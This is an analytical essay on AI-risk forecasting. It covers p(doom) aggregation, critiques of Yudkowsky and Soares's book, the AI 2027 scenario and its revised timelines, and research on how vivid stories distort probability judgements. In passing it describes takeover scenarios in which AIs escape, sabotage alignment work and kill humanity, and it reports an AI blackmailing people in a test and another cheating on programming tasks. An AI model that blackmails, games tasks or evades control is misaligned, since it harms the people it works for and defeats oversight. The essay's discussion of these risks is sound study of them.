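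Froolow got his summary figure of 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight than the ordinary mean to a few very high forecasts when most are low. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%. One reader objected that the ordinary mean is the right figure for bets, and therefore for decisions about money. In his example, your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and you can accept a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your overall chance is 25%, so you gain $5 on average and should accept. If you used the geometric mean of the odds, you would put your chance at about 9% and wrongly refuse.

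The objection is correct. A fund that wants to know how likely a catastrophe is should use the mean, which was 9.65%, no lower than the Future Fund's own estimate of about 9% for the century. Froolow replied that he wasn't strongly attached to 1.6% and that any single figure leaves out the spread. He compared relying on one to buying trousers for a person with the average number of legs. He thought the spread should change which projects people fund, which could be true if research can reveal which kind of world this is. But the reader pointed out that the same 10% risk can be a 50% chance of 1% and a 50% chance of 19%, or a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. Which division is useful depends on which facts people can still change.

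Correlation is a problem here too. Suppose that half of the people surveyed gave 90% to all three steps in the table, and the other half gave 10% to all three. Multiplying each person's three answers together and averaging the results would give 36.5%. Drawing each step's answer at random from the whole group would lower the mean to 12.5%, even though the answers are the same. Carlsmith warned that his own rough calculation with ranges missed some correlations of this sort.

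### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Froolow's conclusion depends on there being many worlds where the risk is low. Yudkowsky and Soares think there are almost none once somebody builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, so it doesn't give a p(doom). If a reader fully accepts the claim but thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will stop anyone from building such a system, her p(doom) is 60%.

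The book keeps its argument separate from its story. It argues that training gives an AI preferences that nobody chose or can predict, and that a powerful enough AI then kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. One of the book's three parts is a story about the escape of a fictional AI called Sable, which Soares has retold in interviews. The authors are confident of the ending but not of the route, so showing that Sable's escape is far-fetched wouldn't refute their argument.

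Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, mostly avoid that mistake, since they don't treat Sable as a failed prediction. They complain that the book tells stories where they expected evidence, with nearly every chapter starting with a parable or being fiction itself. The chapter on misalignment spends more than 1,400 words on an invented company training an invented AI, and in their view it cites practically no experiments. They also say that the book never sets out its premises clearly. A critic of the book has to work out what the premises are before disputing them, whereas a critic of Carlsmith can offer a different number for premise 3. The three reviewers founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say that their own critics accuse them of destroying the world, so they have an interest in the answer.

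Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they argue that a theory of how training shapes an AI's preferences should predict something about existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list evidence in their online supplement, including an AI that blackmailed people in a test, another that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and chatbots that led users into delusions. They say this is what one would expect if AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that humans also blackmail, cheat and flatter.

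That reply is weaker than it looks, because the theory that AI has human drives can also explain nearly anything after the fact. Some human has done almost every bad thing that an AI might do. One reader who answered Barnett and colleagues added that a superintelligence wouldn't need alien preferences to be dangerous. A human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster for everyone else.

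Barnett and colleagues have a better answer to Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution. They point out that evolution could only adjust genes, which contain nothing that a person learns. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so they compare it to a child's upbringing. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. The comparison with upbringing gives a reason to expect a closer match between training and behaviour than the comparison with evolution suggests. It doesn't show that the match will be close enough, because people raised in the same culture still differ in ways that would matter if one of them had unlimited power.

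Yudkowsky and Soares also repeat the claim that developers will get only one try at aligning an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI systems that are too weak to do this and systems that are strong enough. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find and fix problems. They add that OpenAI's language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing them and correcting what went wrong.

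Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in the supplement by comparing AI systems to captive dragons. They argue that how slowly the dragons grow makes little difference if they will all turn on their owners once fully grown. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow upbringing would make them safer. The comparison does at least make clear Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption that good behaviour in a weak system may be no guide to its behaviour once it could win.

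Another reader defended the book's reliance on theory. If an AI behaves well only until it is capable enough to get away with behaving badly, experiments on weaker systems won't reveal the problem, so people have to reason about it in advance. That is a fair reason to take the book's argument seriously without direct proof, but a poor reason to be nearly certain of it, because it also implies that the evidence would look the same if the book were wrong.

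## What happened when forecasters with wide distributions published one story?

Yudkowsky and Soares could argue from a single story because they think almost every path leads to the same outcome. In April 2025, five people who were much less sure where AI was heading also published a single story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might overtake humans at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. None of the five thought AI was more likely than not to do so by then, but many readers took the title as a prediction.

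### How they wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. He left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland had the best all-time record in a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND. Thomas Larsen had done safety research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed Cotra's timelines report, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

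The forecasters started from the present, wrote up the next few months, asked what would happen after that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. According to the web edition of *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

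In the story, an American company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents to speed up its own research. China steals one of them in early 2027. By March, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research faster and more cheaply. By December it has superintelligence. In between, researchers find signs that the newest agent is sabotaging alignment work, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down.

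The story then splits into two endings. If the committee keeps racing, the AI builds successors loyal to itself, governments come to depend on them, and in 2030 these AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down for a few months, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI, which turns out to be aligned, and humans stay in charge. The team wrote the racing ending first because it seemed more plausible to them.

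In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview published in August but recorded earlier, Lifland said the team wrote a second ending because they worried that a single one would make them look more certain than they were. They had also tried to write a more robust happy ending, in which a pause of two or three months isn't enough to solve alignment, but they couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. Trying to write it showed them that several things they hoped for were hard to combine, which is the kind of discovery Wentworth thought mainlines were good for. Another team might have managed it, so the failure is only weak evidence that no such future is possible.

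### What they said about its chances

The web edition calls the scenario a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal, but it also describes the story as one of many possible futures. The team was more confident about 2025 and 2026, for which they mostly extended existing trends. During 2027 in the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

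In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about an 80% chance that AI will progress more slowly than the story describes.

Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had tried to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail. On the biggest questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned, they wrote what they thought most likely. Elsewhere, every option was improbable, so they had to choose an improbable one. For example, they had to give the AI a specific goal, and he recalled putting the chance of that goal at perhaps 10% or 20%.

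In the racing ending, a misaligned AI takes control of the world and kills everybody. Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that an AI in that position would do so, since keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his coauthors put the probability near 50% when they wrote the story. Someone could therefore accept everything in this ending up to 2030 and still think that the AI probably wouldn't kill everybody.

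### A most likely year that is probably wrong

When the story came out, 2027 was at or near the mode of the authors' forecasts, but their medians were later. The mode and median can differ by several years, as in this invented forecast for the arrival of AGI.

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
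| 2031 to 2077 | 1% each year | 100% |

This forecaster's distribution has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030, and its long tail pulls the mean to about 2040. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also say there's an 80% chance it won't be 2027.

The team's real figures follow the same pattern. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Lifland and his colleagues' medians for AGI at the time of publication.

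| | Most likely year, April 2025 | Median, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2027, or close to it | 2031 |

Alexander said only that the other three had later medians than Kokotajlo, though all of them regarded 2027 as the most likely year or close to it.

The distributions behind these medians were very wide. The team published a separate forecast for the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story. Nikola Jurkovic worked on this forecast with Lifland. The figures below come from AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) and from *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which compares the team's views with those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

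| Forecast of a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, extending one trend | 2027 | 2025 to 2039 |
| Lifland, all things considered | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic, all things considered | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three FutureSearch forecasters, using one model | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 |

FutureSearch (2025) helped to write this forecast and called the story scarily plausible, while putting less probability on "soon" than Kokotajlo's team did.

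The way they wrote the story also tended to make it fast. Suppose a project has eight stages, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time and a 20% chance of running six months late. Someone who keeps asking what will probably happen next will write a story with no delays. That story is more likely than any other exact sequence, but its chance is only 17%. The most likely number of delays is one, at 34%, so the most likely finish date is six months later than the one in the story.

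Lifland noticed a similar problem with strange events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, even though it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. He thought the team should perhaps have included more surprises, but he also knew that critics would attack any particular one as absurd.

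The team set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in 2024. His median had slipped to 2028 by publication, but they left the story in 2027, partly because moving it would have taken a great deal of work beyond changing the dates. Lifland thinks takeoff is more likely to be fast if AI arrives early, because if AI can fully automate coding within a year, that step needed little extra computing power and few new ideas, and the next steps will probably need little too. A story set around his own median of 2031 should therefore have a slower takeoff and give politicians more time to react.

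### Readers, critics and rivals

The response was larger than Lifland had expected, at roughly his 90th percentile. Some early press coverage was accurate. The Star told readers that this was a detailed fictional scenario about what could happen. But Lifland found that the title made people focus on the date more than he had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn the date wasn't the team's median forecast.

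One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it slightly disingenuous to choose the most likely year when the lead authors' medians were 2028 and 2031. Lifland replied that the mode is a fair choice if it falls between about the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about the choice. The team probably met the first condition but only partly met the second, because they didn't add a note to the web page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year until November 2025, and they later conceded that they hadn't displayed their old medians prominently.

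Other critics objected to the mathematics. The team had relied heavily on the "time horizon," a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, such as every six months, and 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

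On the faster pattern, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The doublings then take 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … months, which adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum, so an AI that can do one-minute tasks today and one that can do one-day tasks would both reach an infinite horizon in five years.

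| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 85% | 3 years 4 months |
| 90% | 5 years |
| 95% | 10 years |

One critic complained that the team's model hardly depended on what current AI could do. Lifland replied that the medians in the critic's own graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, which he thought was a substantial difference. Much of the forecast depends on how quickly the doubling time for the length of task AI can do gets shorter, which Lifland admits is very hard to determine. For a later version of the model, he estimated this using his intuitions about how much harder a five-minute task is than a one-minute task, and a 500-year task than a 100-year one, and gave some weight to past data.

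His reason for expecting the faster pattern is more convincing than the number he assigns to it. An AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. But this doesn't determine whether such an AI arrives in 2027 or 2053.

Lifland acknowledged some of the errors critics found, including several raised by a blogger called titotal, but rejected titotal's view that such forecasting has little value. In May 2025 a corrected version moved the simplest model's median from 2027 to 2029 and extended its 80% interval to 2052. So the distribution behind the story also rested on judgement, though its equations made it look more rigorous.

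Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect people and institutions to take decades to absorb it. Readers often treated the two publications as opposing predictions, but later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined several of the scenario's authors in a statement of common ground. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that it may not arrive this decade. The two sides could therefore agree on much of what would follow from strong AGI and still disagree about how likely it was to come soon, which neither title made clear.

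### How a delay can appear from nowhere

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The following month, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presented a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had.

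News outlets reported that one of the forecasters was retreating from his prediction. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc.* reported that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline, although even in the forecasters' story nearly everyone is alive until 2030.

In January 2026, AI Futures Project listed errors in the articles. Some implied that the team had once been confident about 2027. Some compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of a new one, or with what the new model produced from median inputs. They also attributed the model's displayed date to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

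The median in the invented table above is three years later than the mode, so someone who reports the mode one year and the median the next will announce a three-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed.

Using median inputs causes a subtler mistake. Suppose AI has two stages left, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so a model that uses the medians gives a total of two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 36%. The chance that exactly one takes ten years, for a total of eleven, is 48%, so the median total is eleven years. Lifland found the same effect in his own forecasts. His medians for automated coding and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months.

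The newspapers exaggerated a real change. The medians for AGI had moved later for both men, after moving earlier for years.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

After the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median moved by two or three years and Lifland's by three or four. Their most likely years moved less, to about 2028 or 2029. Comparing Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median would make the delay look like almost four years. If these changes count as a retreat, then Lifland's much larger move in the other direction, from 2060 to 2031, should have counted as a vindication of people who had expected AI early.

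The team wrote to each of the newspapers. One replied and denied making any mistake, according to a comment under the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

### Why publish only one?

Lifland's main reason for publishing a story, rather than the distribution alone, was that people often said AI might take over without working out what that would look like. A concrete account gives others something to disagree with, helps those who agree decide what to work on, and holds the attention of readers who would never finish an abstract argument. The web edition compares the exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan. Players notice questions they had missed, even though nobody expects a real war to follow the game.

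Alexander hoped that the scenario would provoke people into writing their own, and it sometimes did. Lunt called the team "way off" in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and recorded his own predictions so that he could claim credit later. A table of probabilities might not have provoked him to do this.

The argument against publishing one polished story is that it can draw attention away from other possible outcomes. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they share everything up to the autumn of 2027. In both, one American company leads, China is close behind, and AI improves at enormous speed. Neither covers a world where progress stalls or takeoff lasts ten years, though Lifland considers such worlds quite possible. In the interview he gave a median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, and about a 20% chance that it would take ten years or more. Psychologists have studied whether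 vivid detail makes a story seem more probable than it is.

As a remedy, the team invited people to write alternatives that branched off wherever they thought the story first went wrong, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. Lifland was disappointed with the results, especially given how much attention the original received. He had seen thoughtful responses, but few good scenarios that built on the work or competed with it. The objection has some force because the story reached far more people than any rival did, though those rivals might not have existed without it.

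The misunderstanding about dates would have been much easier to prevent. The team published its distributions with the story, but in appendices that most readers had no need to open. One author later accepted that they should probably have made their uncertainty clearer at the start, or moved the story to a later year. They could have put two medians at the top of the first page without making the story less vivid.

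### Grading the story against events

A story can contain predictions that anyone can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by mid-2025. Other passages are much easier to match. The story describes the AI of early 2026 as "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", and a reader of the team's January post thought Claude 4.5, an Anthropic model, definitely fitted this description. Perhaps it did, but earlier and later systems might have seemed to fit too.

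*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team's latest grading, finds that reality has been moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. If that pace continued, simple division would move the superhuman coder from March 2027 to between about June 2027 and January 2028, and superintelligence from December 2027 to between spring 2028 and early 2029. The team doesn't claim that the rest of the scenario will slow down so evenly. In the story, AI speeds up its own development in 2027, and a modest shortfall in that feedback could cause a much longer delay.

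This is a good result for a forecast that many readers thought ridiculous, but it covers the easier part. The team had said in advance that its account of 2025 and 2026 rested largely on extending straight-line trends, and that everything after that was less certain. The stolen model, the sabotage of alignment research and the vote on whether to slow down all come in 2027. Someone who doubted that AI would ever take over could have made similar predictions about the first two years.

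Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, is hard to grade for another reason. AI Futures Project credits him with foreseeing several developments, including American controls on exports of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, and admits that he also got many things wrong. To judge how impressive this is, a reader would need the complete list of his predictions and some idea of how surprising each one was at the time. His correct predictions are still better evidence than a claim made afterwards, because he published them before the events.

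The date of AGI is different because the story gives only one year, while the team spread its probability across a range of years. The forecaster in the invented table gives 20% to 2027, whereas a sceptic might give 2% to each year.

| What happens | Whom the result favours |
|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2027 | The forecaster, by 10 to 1 |
| 2027 passes without AGI | The sceptic, by about 1.2 to 1 |
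| 2030 passes without AGI | The sceptic, by about 2 to 1 |

If nothing dramatic happens by the start of 2028, people will probably say that *AI 2027* has failed. The story's central date will have been wrong, but that will be only weak evidence against the team's probability distribution, because they had always thought this outcome was the more likely one.

A distribution can also become harder to score. The team now says its forecasts assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, a late arrival won't count against those forecasts, and critics will have to argue about whether the delay was deliberate or the technology was harder to build than the team believed.

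## Does reasoning from one vivid story distort probability judgements?

Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, because everything in the shorter version still has to happen. Yet detailed stories often seem more likely. Psychologists have measured how much a story changes probability judgements, and have found that imagining many different scenarios can also cause problems.

### An invasion of Poland

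In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. They published the results the next year in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Most of the participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations.

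The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students in Canada answered one about a flood. Separate groups saw the two versions of each question.

| Event alone | Average estimate | Event with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the superpowers suspend relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
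| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |

No figure on the right should be higher than the one on its left. Tversky and Kahneman call the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy. They suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, and that the higher answer raises their estimate of the chance that both happen.

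People misjudge the probability of a combination of events much more often when the events are linked. In another experiment, 58% of students thought that a man picked from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man having had a heart attack and a different man being over 55, only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

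Adding a motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a smuggler under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. When one of the possibilities was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. A story about AI taking over usually gives the AI a motive for each step, so it has the features that made these errors common.

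### Which estimate was wrong?

Yudkowsky pointed out in his post *Conjunction Fallacy* that the first group in the Istanbul experiment never saw the version with the invasion, so the forecasters can't be defended by saying that they took "suspend relations" to mean "suspend relations without an invasion". He also asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to his predictions.

People might also mean something looser than probability when they call a story "likely". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking students to choose a sequence of dice rolls, with a $25 prize if it came up. Of those playing for real money, 65% chose a sequence that contained one of the shorter options. This was a worse bet than the shorter sequence, which would come up whenever the longer one did.

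It is harder to say which group in Istanbul was further from the truth. The forecasters who read only about a break in relations may not have thought of Poland, where the government had imposed martial law seven months earlier. If so, the longer question was a useful reminder, and 0.47% might be the better estimate. A reader of *Conjunction Fallacy* made the related point that an inconsistency doesn't show whether the detailed estimate is too high or the bare one is too low. The superpowers didn't suspend relations in 1983, but both groups had thought a suspension less than 1% likely, so the outcome hardly helps to choose between them.

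The same doubt applies to stories about AI. If a reader's p(doom) rises after she reads one, the details may have swayed her, or she may have learned of a danger she had overlooked.

### Explaining what may not be true

Researchers can separate these possibilities better by telling people which outcome to think about. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, gave 307 students information about two firefighters, one successful and one not. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the answers showed no connection between taking risks and being good at the job. Some students had to explain why such a connection might exist, or why it might not. Everyone then estimated the real correlation, on a scale where 1 means the biggest risk-takers are always the best firefighters and −1 means they are always the worst.

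| What the students explained | Their average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers might be worse firefighters | −0.17 |
| Why there might be no connection | 0.29 |
| Why risk-takers might be better firefighters | 0.65 |
| Any two of these three | 0.26 to 0.33 |

The researchers chose which connection each student explained, so the choice gave the students no evidence about firefighters. Students with the same evidence still ended up on opposite sides of zero, so they can't all have moved closer to the truth.

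Hirt and Markman also describe earlier experiments of this kind. In one from 1977, people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have killed himself or given money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but after explaining it they thought it more likely. In another, people who had explained a theory still had more confidence in it a week later.

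Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining how it could happen. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Also asking students to explain the result made no difference. The effect was less consistent in a second experiment, where 93 students imagined a college football team having a good or a bad season. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

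Carroll's explanation is that people judge an event to be more likely when they can picture it easily. If so, trying to picture an event that is hard to imagine could make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, report that imagining a disease made people think they were more likely to contract it if it was easy to imagine, and less likely if it was hard.

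This complicates Soares's request that optimists give a concrete story in which things go well. Suppose an optimist tries to write one, gets stuck and becomes more pessimistic. She has a good reason to change her mind if she discovered that her hopes conflict with each other, but not if she only found a happy ending harder to imagine than extinction. Her new estimate is therefore better supported if she can name the conflict than if she only remembers that the story was hard to write.

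### Adding a second story

In the firefighter experiment, explaining any two outcomes removed the effect. Hirt and Markman tested this further on 115 baseball fans early in the 1993 season. The fans read about the seven teams in one division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Before estimating, some explained how the Expos might finish first, and some of those then explained how another team might.

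| What the fans explained | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to win. An alternative therefore has to be believable to help. If a pessimist about AI follows a careful story of extinction with an implausible one in which the AI simply turns out to be nice, the second story probably won't correct the first one's effect on her readers' probability judgements.

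A second story can reduce the distortion even if it reaches the same conclusion as the first. In an experiment with 548 students and two imaginary high-school football teams, students who explained how a team might win convincingly overestimated its chance of winning. Those who also explained how the same team might win narrowly did not, although the facts they remembered favoured that team more often than those remembered by students who had explained nothing. Hirt and Markman conclude that constructing a second believable story reminds people that the result is hard to predict, which leads them to think of other possibilities. In the firefighter experiment, students who had explained two connections mentioned an average of 1.58 possible connections when justifying their answers, compared with 1.29 for those who had explained only one and 1.55 for those who had explained nothing.

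A scenario with two endings, like *AI 2027*, may therefore help readers more than a scenario with one. But people in these experiments wrote the explanations themselves, which takes much more effort than reading a second ending written by someone else.

Even the baseball fans who explained nothing probably overestimated the Expos' chances. On average, they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher than the Expos. If they thought the Phillies were at least as likely to win, the two teams together would have at least a 92% chance, leaving at most 8% for the other five. Yet they rated four of those five as fairly plausible winners. Asking people about a single outcome may be enough to make them overestimate its probability.

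### When the total reaches 158%

If one story makes its outcome seem too likely, telling a story about every outcome might seem fairer. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, tried something like this with political experts. His method came from consultants who help businesses avoid overconfidence by imagining a wide range of futures and what might cause each one. The economist Bryan Caplan described the results on Econlib (2006).

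Tetlock asked experts to imagine various futures for Canada and the Japanese economy, including several ways Canada might break up. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. As each possibility became more vivid, the experts found it harder to keep the others in mind. The exercise also made them less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

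An expert who notices that her probabilities add up to more than 100% can scale them all down until they total 100%. This makes them consistent but doesn't restore what she believed before, as an example with invented figures shows.

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After it | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country stays together | 75% | 70% | 44% |
| One province leaves | 15% | 40% | 25% |
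| It splits in two | 7% | 28% | 18% |
| It breaks into many pieces | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Her direct estimate that the country would stay together fell only from 75% to 70%. After scaling, it was 44%, which made a break-up more likely than not, because she had imagined three kinds of break-up and only one way to stay together. An AI researcher who describes ten routes to disaster and one happy ending could raise her own p(doom) in the same way, and an optimist who describes ten routes to success could lower his.

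Forecasters can learn to consider scenarios more carefully. In a later tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues gave people less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or developing scenarios. The scenario training included a reminder that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the tournament's training a rare exception to the usual finding that teaching people about their biases does little good.

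### Hedgehogs and foxes

The experts most misled by Tetlock's scenarios were open-minded specialists in the topic. He calls open-minded thinkers "foxes", because they draw on many ideas and change their minds fairly readily. The scenarios misled "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, less because they dismissed strange possibilities.

Foxes did better in general, on both of the measures Tetlock used. For almost twenty years, he asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose support, keep it or gain more. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether, for example, events that an expert gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination measures whether she gives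 higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

One reason may be that foxes learn more from events. Tetlock compared how far experts changed their beliefs with how far they should have, given what they had said beforehand. According to Collins, foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs about 19%. If an expert's confidence in her view should have dropped from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

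According to LeCompte, hedgehogs in *Expert Political Judgment* also predicted too much change and were less accurate than foxes about both the near and the more distant future. The post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* adds that hedgehogs did worse on their own subjects than on others, and that hedgehogs with extreme political views did much worse than moderate ones. Political extremism made little difference among foxes.

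These comparisons did not randomly assign experts a style of thinking, so the foxes may have done better for some other reason. The foxes also beat a weak rival. LeCompte reports that even the foxes lost badly to statistical models, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* states that many experts have difficulty beating a random guess.

Missing a disaster is usually worse than raising a false alarm, which is a good reason to prepare for disasters even when they are unlikely. It doesn't justify stating a higher probability, though a hedgehog might defend predicting too much change as a sensible precaution.

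The same trade-off between the two styles appears in judgements about history. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2017) found that experts with strong theories were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. But the more effort experts put into exploring alternative histories, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

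Tetlock sorted experts into hedgehogs and foxes by how many ideas they relied on. A person can tell one story while relying on many ideas, or give a wide distribution based on a single theory, so this difference between Yudkowsky and Shah doesn't establish that one is a hedgehog and the other a fox. Tetlock's results are a reason to be careful with anyone's big theory, but they are weaker evidence against telling a story. Yudkowsky's worldview does sound like a hedgehog's in Vaniver's description, because it seemed to Vaniver meant to explain everything at once.

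### From baseball to AI

None of these experiments was about AI. Most of the people in them were students who had spent a few minutes on a subject they didn't care much about, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano had been thinking about AI for many years. Knowledge offered some protection in the baseball experiment. Among fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball tended to give the Expos a lower chance. But the professionals in Istanbul made the same mistake as students, and in Tetlock's exercises specialist knowledge seemed to make foxes' judgements worse. Perhaps knowledge helps people question a single story they are given, but also helps them invent many convincing ones.

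The questions were also mostly about the next year or so, and people had ordinary experience of elections, floods and baseball seasons, whereas nobody has seen a superhuman AI. A story about one could be more influential, because readers have less knowledge to set against it, or more useful, because they may never have considered the possibility. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that they designed their questions to produce errors, so their percentages don't show how often people make such errors in daily life.

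Researchers could repeat the Istanbul experiment with questions about AI. One group would estimate the probability that people will lose control of AI by 2040, and another the probability that an AI will steal a copy of itself, hide on rented computers, and take control by 2040. If the second figure was higher, the details would have affected at least one group's judgement. A third group could read the story, write a believable alternative, and then answer the first question. This would test whether Hirt and Markman's remedy works on a subject where nobody knows the answer.

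The effect can favour optimistic stories as well as pessimistic ones. Tversky and Kahneman note that scenarios lead people to judge an outcome reached by a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, more likely than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A reader may therefore overestimate the probability of a tidy story in which AI escapes, or of one in which companies notice the danger, governments agree on rules and researchers solve alignment in time.

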